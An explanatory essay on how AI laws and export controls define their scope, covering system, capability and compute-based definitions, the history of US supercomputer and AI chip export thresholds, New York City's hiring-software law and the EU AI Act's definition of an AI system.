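# How AI laws define what they regulate: systems, capabilities and computing power

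## What a scope definition does and what it can name

Laws that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) depend on a scope definition, the clause that determines which things or persons a law applies to. A company outside the definition has no duties under the law, however strict the duties are for companies inside it. Some laws name a kind of software, such as programs that use machine learning to rank job applicants. Others name AI models that perform well enough, or could do enough harm, to need supervision. Since 2023, several governments have used the amount of computation that goes into training a model. Export controls on computers had used the speed of the machines for decades before that.

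*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides a law's scope into what it regulates, whom it regulates, where it applies and when it applies. Disputes over AI laws have mostly been about what they regulate and whom.

### How a definition can settle a case

The U.S. Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls and texts to mobile phones from an "automatic telephone dialing system", and a dispute over Facebook's text messages depended on how the Act defines that term. Facebook had sent unsolicited texts to a phone number in its database, and the recipient sued. On April 1, 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with Facebook. According to Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Answers the Call* (2021), the justices held that a device falls under the Act only if it can use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers it calls. Facebook's system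 worked from a stored list, so the restriction did not apply, whether or not the recipient had wanted the messages. Shanor's *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* describes such generators as obsolescent. Congress had written the definition around the telemarketing equipment of 1991, and thirty years later it did not cover a common way of sending mass texts.

New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers since July 2023 to commission a yearly bias audit of certain hiring software and publish the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection describes a covered tool as one that uses machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI, helps employers make employment decisions, and "substantially assists or replaces discretionary decision-making". Most of the difficulty with this definition comes from the words "substantially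 assists". Under the department's rules, an employer meets that condition by relying on the software's score alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could therefore use identical software but only one be covered by the law, because they describe their hiring processes differently.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job seekers. A missing report did not prove a violation, because the employer might use no such tool or might have decided that its tool was out of scope, and nobody outside the company could tell which. The study calls this condition "null compliance", meaning that researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick,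 Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found only 116 published audits from between July 2023 and early November 2024.

Weak enforcement may also be to blame. The law gave the department no power to look for violations itself, so it relied on complaints from job seekers, who had little means of knowing that a tool had scored them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) recounts that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the department handled complaints. Even with more active enforcement, the definition would still require the department to establish how much weight each employer's hiring managers really gave to a score.

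### What a law can name

According to Schuett, a scope definition can name how a system is made, what people use it for or what it can do. Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. For these models, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) adds the cost of building the model, the size of the developer and the model's impact once people use it. Most AI laws and export controls use one or more of the five options below.

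| What the law names | Term | Example of a criterion | When the answer is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, by technique, function or use | System definition | Facial recognition for police work | When someone chooses the design or the use |
| A model, by performance or possible harm | Capability definition | Score on a test of finding security flaws | After training and testing |
| A training run, by operations | Infrastructure definition | Total operations above a fixed number | As an estimate, before training starts |
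| Hardware, by speed | Infrastructure definition | Operations per second of a chip or cluster | When the maker or builder specifies it |
| A developer, by size | Entity test | Annual revenue or research spending | From the company's accounts |

The last column limits what duties a legislator can impose. Bommasani and colleagues note that a law can hardly tell a developer how to manage training data if the developer learns only after release that the law applies. They also ask whether people agree on how to measure the quantity and whether an outsider can verify it, and they cite New York's hiring law as a warning about letting companies decide whether a law covers them.

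Companies already count their staff and revenue, so entity tests look comparatively easy to apply. But in June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues advised against generic tests of company size. Some leading AI developers had few employees by the standards of big business, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small firm could build an influential model. A test of size alone would also cover large firms in other industries that were only trying out AI.

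Capability definitions come closer to what legislators worry about, but their wording is unsettled. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several meanings of "frontier AI": models that match or exceed the best existing ones, models that could have dangerous capabilities, and models above a set amount of training computation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a relative test, which counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its benchmark performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. This threshold rises as the field advances, and more systems meet it when progress is fast, because last year's best score is then further below this year's. A developer also cannot tell whether its own system qualifies without knowing how its competitors' models perform. Regulators have more often chosen thresholds of computing power, revenue or spending, as *Frontier AI Auditing*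 acknowledges.

### Computing power and what it stands for

Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. The trained model then applies those weights to users' requests, which is called inference. A single request takes far less computation than training, but a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the total computation used for inference can then exceed that used for training by several orders of magnitude.

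People in the field use "compute" for both the hardware and the work it does, which causes some confusion in legal texts. The work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single pieces of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Total FLOP measures how much computation a task used, and FLOP per second measures how fast a chip or cluster works, much as a car's distance driven differs from its speed. If a cluster has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, and the training software uses 40 percent of that capacity, the cluster delivers 4×10^19 FLOP per second. A training run of 3×10^26 FLOP then takes 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days. A cluster half as fast could reach the same total in twice the time, so a limit on speed and a limit on total operations regulate different things, even when the drafters of both have the same model in mind.

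Legislators count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, known as training compute, because researchers have found that compute is related to performance. As developers increase compute, along with data and the size of the model, the model's prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve, a pattern called a scaling law. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance then jumped well above chance at about 2×10^22 operations (FLOP). Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* replies that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, since someone using a model for mathematics wants to know whether the answer is right. Training compute still gives a rough idea of how capable a model will be, and the developer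 can estimate that compute before training begins, when there is no model to test.

Lawmakers in other fields also rely on a measurable quantity when they cannot measure a risk directly. Bank supervisors in the United States cannot observe how much damage a bank's collapse would do, so the law subjects banks with at least $250 billion in assets to closer scrutiny. The European Union's Digital Services Act places heavier duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. For AI, governments have set similar thresholds for training compute, at 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later revoked. Such proxies are useful only to the extent that they track the risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a compute threshold as a first filter that should lead to closer examination, and Bommasani and colleagues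 likewise reject training compute as the sole test.

### Rules, standards and misfit

A legislator could cover "models trained with more than 10^26 operations" or "models that pose a severe risk to public safety". Lawyers call the first a rule, because the legislature fixes its content before anyone acts. The second is a standard, which a regulator or court gives content afterwards, case by case. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their economic costs. Rules usually cost more to write, because someone has to work out in advance where the line belongs, while standards cost more to use, because everyone who wants to obey must predict how an official will apply them, and the official must then do the analysis.

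A rule is cheaper overall than a standard when W < n(s − r), where W is the extra cost of writing the rule, s and r are the costs of applying the standard and the rule once, and n is the number of times people have to apply the law. This favours a rule when the law is applied often and a standard when cases are rare or highly varied. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

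When the inequality is applied to the question of whether an AI law covers a developer, n is large, even though only a few companies train the largest models. Every developer has to answer that question, including thousands who are nowhere near the line, and most can answer it at once if the law sets a numerical threshold. Once the law has singled out a few developers, a standard may well be the cheaper way to decide what each of them must do, so one law can sensibly use a number for its scope and a standard for its duties.

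The usual complaint against rules is that they fit badly. A definition is over-inclusive when it covers things that do not pose the risk the law targets, and under-inclusive when it misses things that do. A law on reinforcement learning, a technique in which software learns from rewards, would cover harmless game-playing programs. A compute threshold set for large general models could miss a narrow scientific one. MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, generated tens of thousands of toxic candidate molecules in under six hours when researchers reversed its goal, and models in such fields may need very little compute. Risk also varies continuously, so a threshold will fit imperfectly wherever it is set. Kaplow argues that fit depends on how detailed a law is, not on whether it is a rule. Drafters can improve a rule's fit by adding tiers and exceptions, though these make it harder to write and read.

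Schuett argues that a definition should not only fit well but also be precise, understandable, practicable for the people who apply it, and flexible enough to survive technical change. Schuett finds the term "artificial intelligence" too broad and too vague by these criteria to set a law's scope, and prefers definitions that combine technique, use and capability. The case against "AI" is persuasive, but Schuett's high rating of capabilities for precision is less so, because it rests on examples such as whether a machine can physically manipulate its surroundings. A capability such as helping a novice build a weapon is a matter of degree, and whether a model has it depends on the novice and on the test. Schuett expects a similar difficulty with general intelligence, and doubts that any legal definition of it would be precise enough.

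### Should the law avoid naming a technology?

Many legislators and scholars favour technology-neutral drafting, which describes general characteristics instead of naming particular technologies. They hope that laws written this way will last longer and treat old and new products alike. The telephone case seems to support them, since a definition that did not mention a number generator might have covered Facebook's text messages.

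Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* disputes the premise, using copyright as its main example. Greenberg argues that legislators cannot foresee the harm an old law will do when applied to a new product, that innovators cannot tell what the law covers, and that the outcome depends on how a particular judge sees the technology. Congress may also neglect to update a law that it believes to be future-proof. Birnhack's *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law* doubts that fully neutral drafting is possible, because laws that name no technology still assume a particular kind, and the assumption becomes visible only when a different technology arrives.

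A compute threshold is a good candidate for Birnhack's method. It rests on the assumption that developers obtain capability mainly by using more computation in training, though it looks neutral because it names no product or model design. Developers can also obtain capability by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference compute.

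The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses concluded in 2007 that neutral wording can treat existing technologies fairly but fails once technology changes, and that legislators should worry less about phrasing and more about institutions that can keep the law up to date. Bommasani and colleagues recommend something similar for AI: governments should be able to change the metric as well as the threshold. This is probably sounder than relying on wording, though companies will find it harder to plan around a definition that can change.

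### Four test cases

Four imaginary cases help in comparing scope definitions, because they differ in the properties that the definitions name.

A bank scores loan applicants with logistic regression, a statistical method much older than today's AI. The method combines a few facts about each applicant, such as income and missed payments, into a probability of default. The bank can fit the formula on an ordinary laptop. The program can only estimate this probability, but its output may determine whether a family gets a mortgage.

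A developer trains a general-purpose model with 3×10^26 FLOP. The model can write text and software and answer questions in many fields, and its users will find applications the developer did not plan.

A second company uses distillation, training a small model on this large model's outputs so that it gains much of the large model's ability with far less compute. The training takes 10^24 FLOP, one three-hundredth of the large model's total, which the cluster in the earlier calculation could do in about seven hours. Drafters have to decide whether the small model's total should also include computation that went into the large one.

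Finally, an operator owns a cluster of 100,000 AI chips. The operator can use it to train a model, rent it to strangers or run inference for paying customers, and can switch between these uses without changing the chips. The cluster itself is not a model and has no capabilities of its own.

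## Hardware thresholds in export control, from supercomputers to AI chips

Export controls on computers go back to the Cold War, when the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, founded in 1949. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries.

The controls were fairly simple at first because only a few supercomputers existed and US firms had built almost all of them (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). Officials worried that a foreign government would use a supercomputer to design nuclear weapons, simulate their explosions or manage a battle. Companies therefore needed a license from the Commerce Department to export a machine above a set speed.

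### How the government rated a computer

In 1991 the department began rating computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of speed like FLOP per second. The rating was theoretical because manufacturers calculated it from the machine's design without running a program. They multiplied the number of operations each processor could complete in a second by 1/3 + b/96, where b is the length of the numbers in bits. A 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds, so a processor that performed 300 million 32-bit operations per second scored 200 MTOPS. Another formula combined the processors' scores into one rating for the whole machine, its "composite theoretical performance".

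This rating was a rough proxy for a machine's usefulness to a weapons program. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, cites a 1998 study that found 172 military applications running on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. According to the study, a faster machine might fail at a problem that a slower one had solved. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter with a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer and the first atomic weapons with slide rules. No particular speed separated dangerous computers from harmless ones, so officials based the threshold mostly on which machines they could still keep from buyers.

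### The threshold from 1992 to 2002

In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no license, and tier 4, which included Iran and Libya, could buy practically nothing. Most of the argument was about tier 3, which had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. The table combines figures from McLoughlin and Fergusson with figures from GAO.

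| Date of announcement or rule | License needed above (MTOPS) | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Exports in general |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports in general |
| January 1996 | 7,000 (military buyers 2,000) | Tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 (military buyers 6,500) | Tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Tier 3, civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3, all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3, all buyers |
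| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3, all buyers |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, even though the last figure applied to a more sensitive group of countries than the first. It rose mostly because ordinary computers got faster. By 2004 a typical new desktop scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, or 30 to 60 times the 1992 threshold. The upper figure is well above the speed at which every Chinese buyer had needed a license in 1996.

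In August 2000, the fastest mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and manufacturers told the government that eight-processor computers scoring 26,000 would be widely available early the next year. The administration therefore set the threshold slightly higher, at 28,000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) wrote it into the regulations in October, and President Clinton replaced it with 85,000 in January 2001. Clinton also said the controls should end because there was no meaningful standard to base them on, but the law still required them.

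The Bush administration used the same method a year later. One Intel Itanium processor scored 6,500 MTOPS and a popular server with 32 of them scored 190,000, which became the new threshold. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) concluded that the administration had not justified the increase. GAO auditors had complained for years that officials relied on whether computers were "widely available" and "controllable", terms that no law or regulation defined, without working out what a hostile government could do with the computers.

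### The duties Congress added

Congress wanted a check on these increases. According to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997), Congress acted after reports that Russia and China had evaded the controls and acquired US supercomputers. In one case, Russia had reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory. President Clinton twice threatened to veto the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998 but signed it in November 1997.

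Under the act as later amended, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, a company planning to send a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country had to notify the Commerce Department. Commerce then had 24 hours to pass the notice to the departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the arms control agency. If any of them objected in writing within ten days, the company needed a license. Commerce also had to check on each such computer after delivery. To support those checks, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998) required exporters to report the buyer's name and address within 30 days of shipment.

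The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* predicted that these duties would involve only about two notices a week. By the summer of 2000, however, a single mass-market processor could score well above 2,000 MTOPS. In January 2002, a Commerce official told Congress that about 700 inspections were overdue, some for computers that were by then too slow to need a license.

The president could raise the notice threshold of 2,000, but only after sending Congress a report on foreign supply, all potential military uses and the consequences for national security. The new threshold took effect 180 days after the report. Because of this wait, the license threshold rose to 28,000 immediately in August 2000, but the notice threshold had to stay at 12,500 until February 26, 2001. By then the administration had already announced a threshold of 85,000. Congress cut the wait to 60 days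 for later changes.

The reports were incomplete. GAO found that the August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 known military applications. Forty-seven of the 172 had run on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the administration was exempting from license requirements for civilian buyers.

The controls had some effect in these years, because a buyer who wanted a single fast computer still had good reason to want an American one. GAO's *Export Controls* testimony of September 1998 concluded that tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from suppliers outside the United States. Russia, China and India had built high-performance machines, but these probably had limited capabilities.

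### Clusters of ordinary machines

Instead of a single fast computer, buyers could also use a cluster, in which many ordinary computers work on parts of one problem and exchange results over a network. A Commerce advisory committee reported in May 1999 that builders had reached about 70,000 MTOPS with readily available parts, two and a half times the threshold that the president set the following year. Every part of such a cluster could be legal to export without a license. GAO found that connecting the computers cost only 10 to 30 percent as much as the computers, and included a photograph of a cluster at a research center in India, a tier 3 country.

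Based on this evidence, GAO called the whole control system "ineffective". That seems right if the aim was to deny computing power to governments, though clusters had limits. They reached at most about a third of the performance of the best parallel supercomputers, they took more labor to run, and some problems cannot be split into parts for separate machines to solve at the same time. A control on single machines could still work for those problems.

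The rating had become unreliable too. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or exchange it with other processors. A 1997 meeting of officials, companies and academics had found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

GAO collected twelve alternatives, and most had obvious problems. Counting processors would have been simple, but the industry did not agree on what a processor was. A standard test program would have measured real performance, but the result depended on the buyer's operating system. Some experts proposed tying the threshold to the public list of the world's 500 fastest computers so that it would rise automatically. Others wanted to control the equipment that links computers together, but the industry thought this was hopeless because factories all over the world made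 it. Another alternative was to monitor exported machines remotely, which resembles the chip-level checks that people now propose for AI.

### Adjusted peak performance

The government replaced MTOPS in April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security, as the Commerce Department's export office was by then called, explained in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that the old formula treated cheap computers built from common processors much like specially ordered supercomputers. The formula also counted operations on short numbers, which ordinary processors had come to perform very quickly for sound and video, and so overstated those processors' value for scientific work by up to a factor of two.

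The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. For each processor, the manufacturer multiplies the peak rate by a weight and then adds up the results:

APP = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second. The weight w is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other kind. The bureau chose the weights to approximate how the two kinds performed on real applications. The license threshold was 0.75 "weighted teraflops". A vector machine therefore reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and a non-vector machine at 2.5 trillion.

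This definition was better because it focused on computers that a cluster could not easily replace. The bureau also acknowledged that Chinese organizations had built large clusters from common parts, and it set the threshold with those in mind. But the threshold was still a fixed speed, and processors were quickly getting faster. Manufacturers expected to be selling a processor rated at 0.0384 by the end of 2007, and a machine with twenty of them would exceed the threshold.

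### The AI chip rule of October 2022

In October 2022 the bureau applied a speed threshold to individual chips. It wanted to limit China's ability to develop AI and supercomputers for military planning, weapons design and surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to send a chip to China if the chip met both of these conditions:

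- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.
- Its processing speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits, came to 4,800 or more.

A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. Multiplying by bit length matters because AI developers often use short numbers, which the 2006 measure ignores. The condition on data exchange addressed the clustering problem. A large training run is spread across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so chips with slow connections spend much of their time waiting. The bureau could control chips built to work in large groups, even though it could not control every cable and switch.

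The rule was also easy to check. An exporter had to use the highest figures that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so a customs officer or a competitor could repeat the calculation.

The bureau used a different test for whole supercomputers. As quoted by KPMG, it covered systems with at least 100 petaflops (10^17 FLOP per second) at 64 bits within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a cube 35 feet on each side. The volume limit let the rule treat a cluster as one machine, which the controls of the 1990s had no way to do. The 2023 executive order on AI later defined clusters differently.

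Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, avoided the chip threshold almost immediately. Its A100 could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and could exchange 600 gigabytes per second. By early November 2022 the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged only 400 gigabytes per second, so it met only one of the two conditions and needed no license. Nvidia later did the same with its next generation, selling the H800 in place of the H100.

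### The rewrite of October 2023

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from November 17, 2023, removed the condition on data exchange. It kept the threshold of 4,800 and renamed the measure "total processing performance". The A800, which scored 4,992, now needed a license regardless of the speed of its connections.

This created a new opening, similar to the cluster problem of 1999, because a buyer could combine several smaller chips that each scored below 4,800. This time the bureau planned for it by adding "performance density", which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. A chip that scored only 1,600 needed a license if its density was 5.92 or more, which meant an area of about 270 square millimeters or less. According to Export Compliance Daily, the bureau wanted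 to stop companies from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips".

The density test alone would have covered some chips for video games and other consumer products. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, describes an exemption for chips that score below 4,800 and that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centers. This exemption added a condition about purpose to a purely numerical definition, and a maker can change how it markets a chip more easily than it can change the chip itself.

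### Where the rules stand in late 2026

These thresholds don't cover renting chips. If each of the operator's 100,000 AI chips in the earlier test cases performs 10^15 16-bit operations per second, it scores 16,000, more than three times the threshold, and an operator in China would need a license to import it. But an operator in a country with looser rules could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese company. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes this as the gap the Commerce Department set out to close in November 2026.

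The new rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to overseas data centers that provide significant computing power to companies from restricted countries, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Licensing therefore now depends on who the data center's customers are as well as how fast its chips are. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) adds that the rule extends license requirements to five more countries. Reports differ on the start date. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives November 19, while Inquisitr reports a 90-day delay.

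A threshold determines only which sales need permission, so China's access to fast chips can change a great deal while the definition stays the same. In the same month, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of the bureau had pressed staff to speed up approval of sales of the H200, a chip far above the 4,800 threshold.

### Who changed the number, and how fast

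In the supercomputer years, the executive branch could raise the license threshold almost at will, while Congress had slowed changes to the notice threshold. The performance measure, MTOPS, was harder to change than either threshold. A study for the government called it a poor basis for export control in 1995, but the replacement did not come until 2006. Even when everyone agreed, the process took a year. The United States proposed the new threshold in April 2005 to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of 40 countries that had succeeded CoCom. The members accepted it in December, the president reported to Congress in February, and the rule appeared in April 2006. A later increase took longer. According to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, Wassenaar members agreed on it in December 2009, but the report did not reach Congress until February 2011.

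The Bureau of Industry and Security left some thresholds unchanged while raising others. In 2006 it admitted that it had "repeatedly overlooked" a 500 MTOPS threshold used to decide which license applications needed a special review. A separate anti-terrorism control still began at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of a 1985 Intel 386 processor, and the bureau converted that figure to the new unit and kept it. A law that repeats a threshold in several places should probably define it once and refer back to it.

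For AI chips, the bureau acted alone and published its rules before asking for comments. In 2023 it defended this by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. That argument is strong for export controls, where advance warning helps the people the rule targets, but weaker for most other AI laws. Acting quickly also had a drawback, because Nvidia took about a month to design around the first rule and the bureau took thirteen months to put a correction into force. More consultation might not have helped, since the bureau had asked its technical advisers before publishing the first version.

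Computer makers in the 1990s had less need to redesign their products, because they could supply the sales forecasts that justified a higher threshold. Nvidia faced a fixed threshold, so it redesigned its chips. The 2022 rule joined its two conditions with "and", so the company could avoid the controls by reducing connection speed alone. The 2023 rule joins alternative conditions with "or", so a chip has to stay below all of them. Nvidia still built another model for China, the H20, to fit under the new limits, but this time it had to give up much of the processing speed.

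## Defining AI as a kind of software, 2018 to 2026

Legislators who wanted to regulate AI in general had to describe it in words, because no figure comparable to a chip's published speed separates AI from other software. Their descriptions also fit a lot of ordinary software, and the laws that impose serious duties add a condition about what people use the software for.

### Definitions that came before duties

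The US defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, which became law in August 2018, has a five-part definition of AI in section 238(g). Stanford Law School and Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reproduce the text. It includes any of the following:

- a system that works in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learns from data and improves
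- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, thought, planning, communication or physical action
- a system meant to think or act like a human, such as a neural network
- a set of techniques, including machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task
- a system meant to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that pursues goals

A pocket calculator arguably approximates a cognitive task, since people used to do arithmetic for a living. Comparisons with humans are also hard to apply, because nobody has a test for whether a task requires "human-like" thought, and people often stop believing that a task requires it once a machine performs that task routinely.

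This did little harm at first, because section 238 set up a Defense Department program and did not regulate companies. If officials were unsure whether a project qualified, they could decide for themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), Congress had told the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition by August 13, 2019, and the US government still had no official definition in January 2019. Congress and the White House later reused the five-part text for other federal programs. In 2020 Congress also wrote a quite different definition into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, so federal law now contains both.

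That other definition came almost word for word from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. In May 2019 the OECD had defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings, for objectives that humans define. The OECD's definition dropped the comparisons with human thought, but it also covers a spreadsheet that projects next year's sales.

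The OECD revised its definition of AI in November 2023, while the European Union was finishing its AI Act. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the OECD expected the EU to adopt the new wording. A system's objectives could now be "explicit or implicit", because a model can acquire from its training data goals that no developer wrote down. The OECD also added "content" to the list of outputs, which made clear that the definition covered programs that generate text or images. Most importantly, the system now had to "infer" how to produce its outputs.

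### The list of techniques that the EU dropped

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had begun with a different method. Its proposal of April 2021 defined AI as software that a developer made with one or more of the techniques in an annex. The annex had three groups:

- machine learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules that specialists have supplied
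- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimization methods

A developer could compare a product with this list, and the Commission could update the list without new legislation. But the list was too broad, mostly because of its last group. Statisticians have fitted lines to data for two centuries, and a program that finds the shortest delivery route uses search and optimization. The list could also become too narrow, because a new technique would be outside the law until the Commission added it.

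In December 2022 the member governments cut the list to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to replace it with wording close to the OECD's, and the final Act of 2024 did so. According to *Recital 12* of the Act's explanatory preamble, the legislators wanted a definition that matched the work of international organizations and left room for rapid technical change, but still separated AI from "simpler traditional software".

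The same recital names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as the techniques that allow a system to infer. Two of the annex's three groups of techniques therefore remain as guidance for interpreting the definition. Lawyers still have to discuss techniques, but the Commission can no longer update an official list of them.

A legislature could also name machine learning alone, as Montana did in a 2025 law that covers a "machine learning-based system". Many developers can quickly tell whether their program meets this definition, since they know whether they fitted it to data or wrote its rules by hand. The definition also focuses the law on programs whose workings are hard to inspect.

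A law with such a narrow definition misses harmful programs that follow simple rules. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, averaged people's annual income over the year and sent hundreds of thousands of them unlawful demands to repay welfare benefits. The calculation needed no machine learning. A narrow definition also creates an incentive to train a model, extract the rules it has learned and have a programmer rewrite them as ordinary code. And it doesn't settle the hardest cases, because textbooks present logistic regression, which the bank in the test cases uses, as both classical statistics and machine learning.

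### Article 3(1), element by element

Article 3(1) of the AI Act has applied since February 2, 2025, together with the Act's bans on certain practices. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the article's definition into seven elements. The last column of the table shows what each element excludes, according to the Commission.

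| Element | Wording | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | "machine-based system" | Nothing that runs on a computer; quantum and biological computers count too |
| Autonomy | "varying levels of autonomy" | Systems that people operate entirely by hand |
| Adaptiveness | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Nothing, because of the word "may" |
| Objectives | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Almost nothing |
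| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Software that only carries out rules people wrote |
| Outputs | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Very little, since older software also makes predictions |
| Influence | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Very little, since an effect on data flows is enough |

A program can be autonomous even if a person must type in every input, as long as it then generates an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. The Act does not require adaptiveness, which means that a system keeps learning while people use it. If the Act did, it would not cover most chatbots, whose weights stay fixed after release.

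The definition therefore relies almost entirely on inference to distinguish AI from other software. Engineers use the word to mean running a finished model, but here it also covers how developers build the system. In the Commission's view, a system infers if its developers used machine learning, or encoded knowledge from which the system can reason. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) describes inference more simply as producing output without being bound solely by rules that humans defined.

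### Where the Commission drew the line

The European Commission approved the guidelines in draft on February 6, 2025, and issued the final version on July 29. They exclude several kinds of software from the definition of AI. One is basic data processing, such as database searches, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards. Another is simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average. A third is "classical heuristics", which are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer, as in a chess program that looks several moves ahead and scores each position by a fixed formula. The guidelines also exclude some machine learning, such as models that speed up a physics simulation of the atmosphere or allocate a satellite's bandwidth.

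Each exclusion is plausible by itself, but together they are hard to reconcile, as logistic regression best shows. The Commission excludes systems that improve or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods", because they do not go beyond basic data processing. A lawyer could read this as excluding every program that uses logistic regression, or only programs that fit regression formulas faster. The broader reading conflicts with the Commission's own description of basic data processing as involving no learning at any stage. A bank that fits such a formula to past loans, each recorded as repaid or not, is doing what the guidelines elsewhere call supervised learning and treat as AI.

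The chess program causes a similar problem. It works by search, yet the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic-based techniques that count as AI. The definition excludes software that simply executes human rules, but it covers early expert systems for medical diagnosis, whose knowledge consists of rules from doctors. The difference is presumably that an expert system combines its rules to reach conclusions nobody wrote down. However, a programmer could write out all those conclusions in advance and get the same advice from a program outside the definition.

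Two of the Commission's criteria, age and performance, have little to do with how software works. Under the first, long and settled use of a method suggests that it is only basic data processing. But researchers built neural networks in the 1950s, and today's methods will also become old. Under the second, a system is outside the definition if a basic statistical rule could perform as well, even if the system technically uses machine learning. Taken literally, this would exempt a large neural network that forecasts sales no better than a simple average. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, criticizes this reasoning and concludes that the guidelines "add to the confusion".

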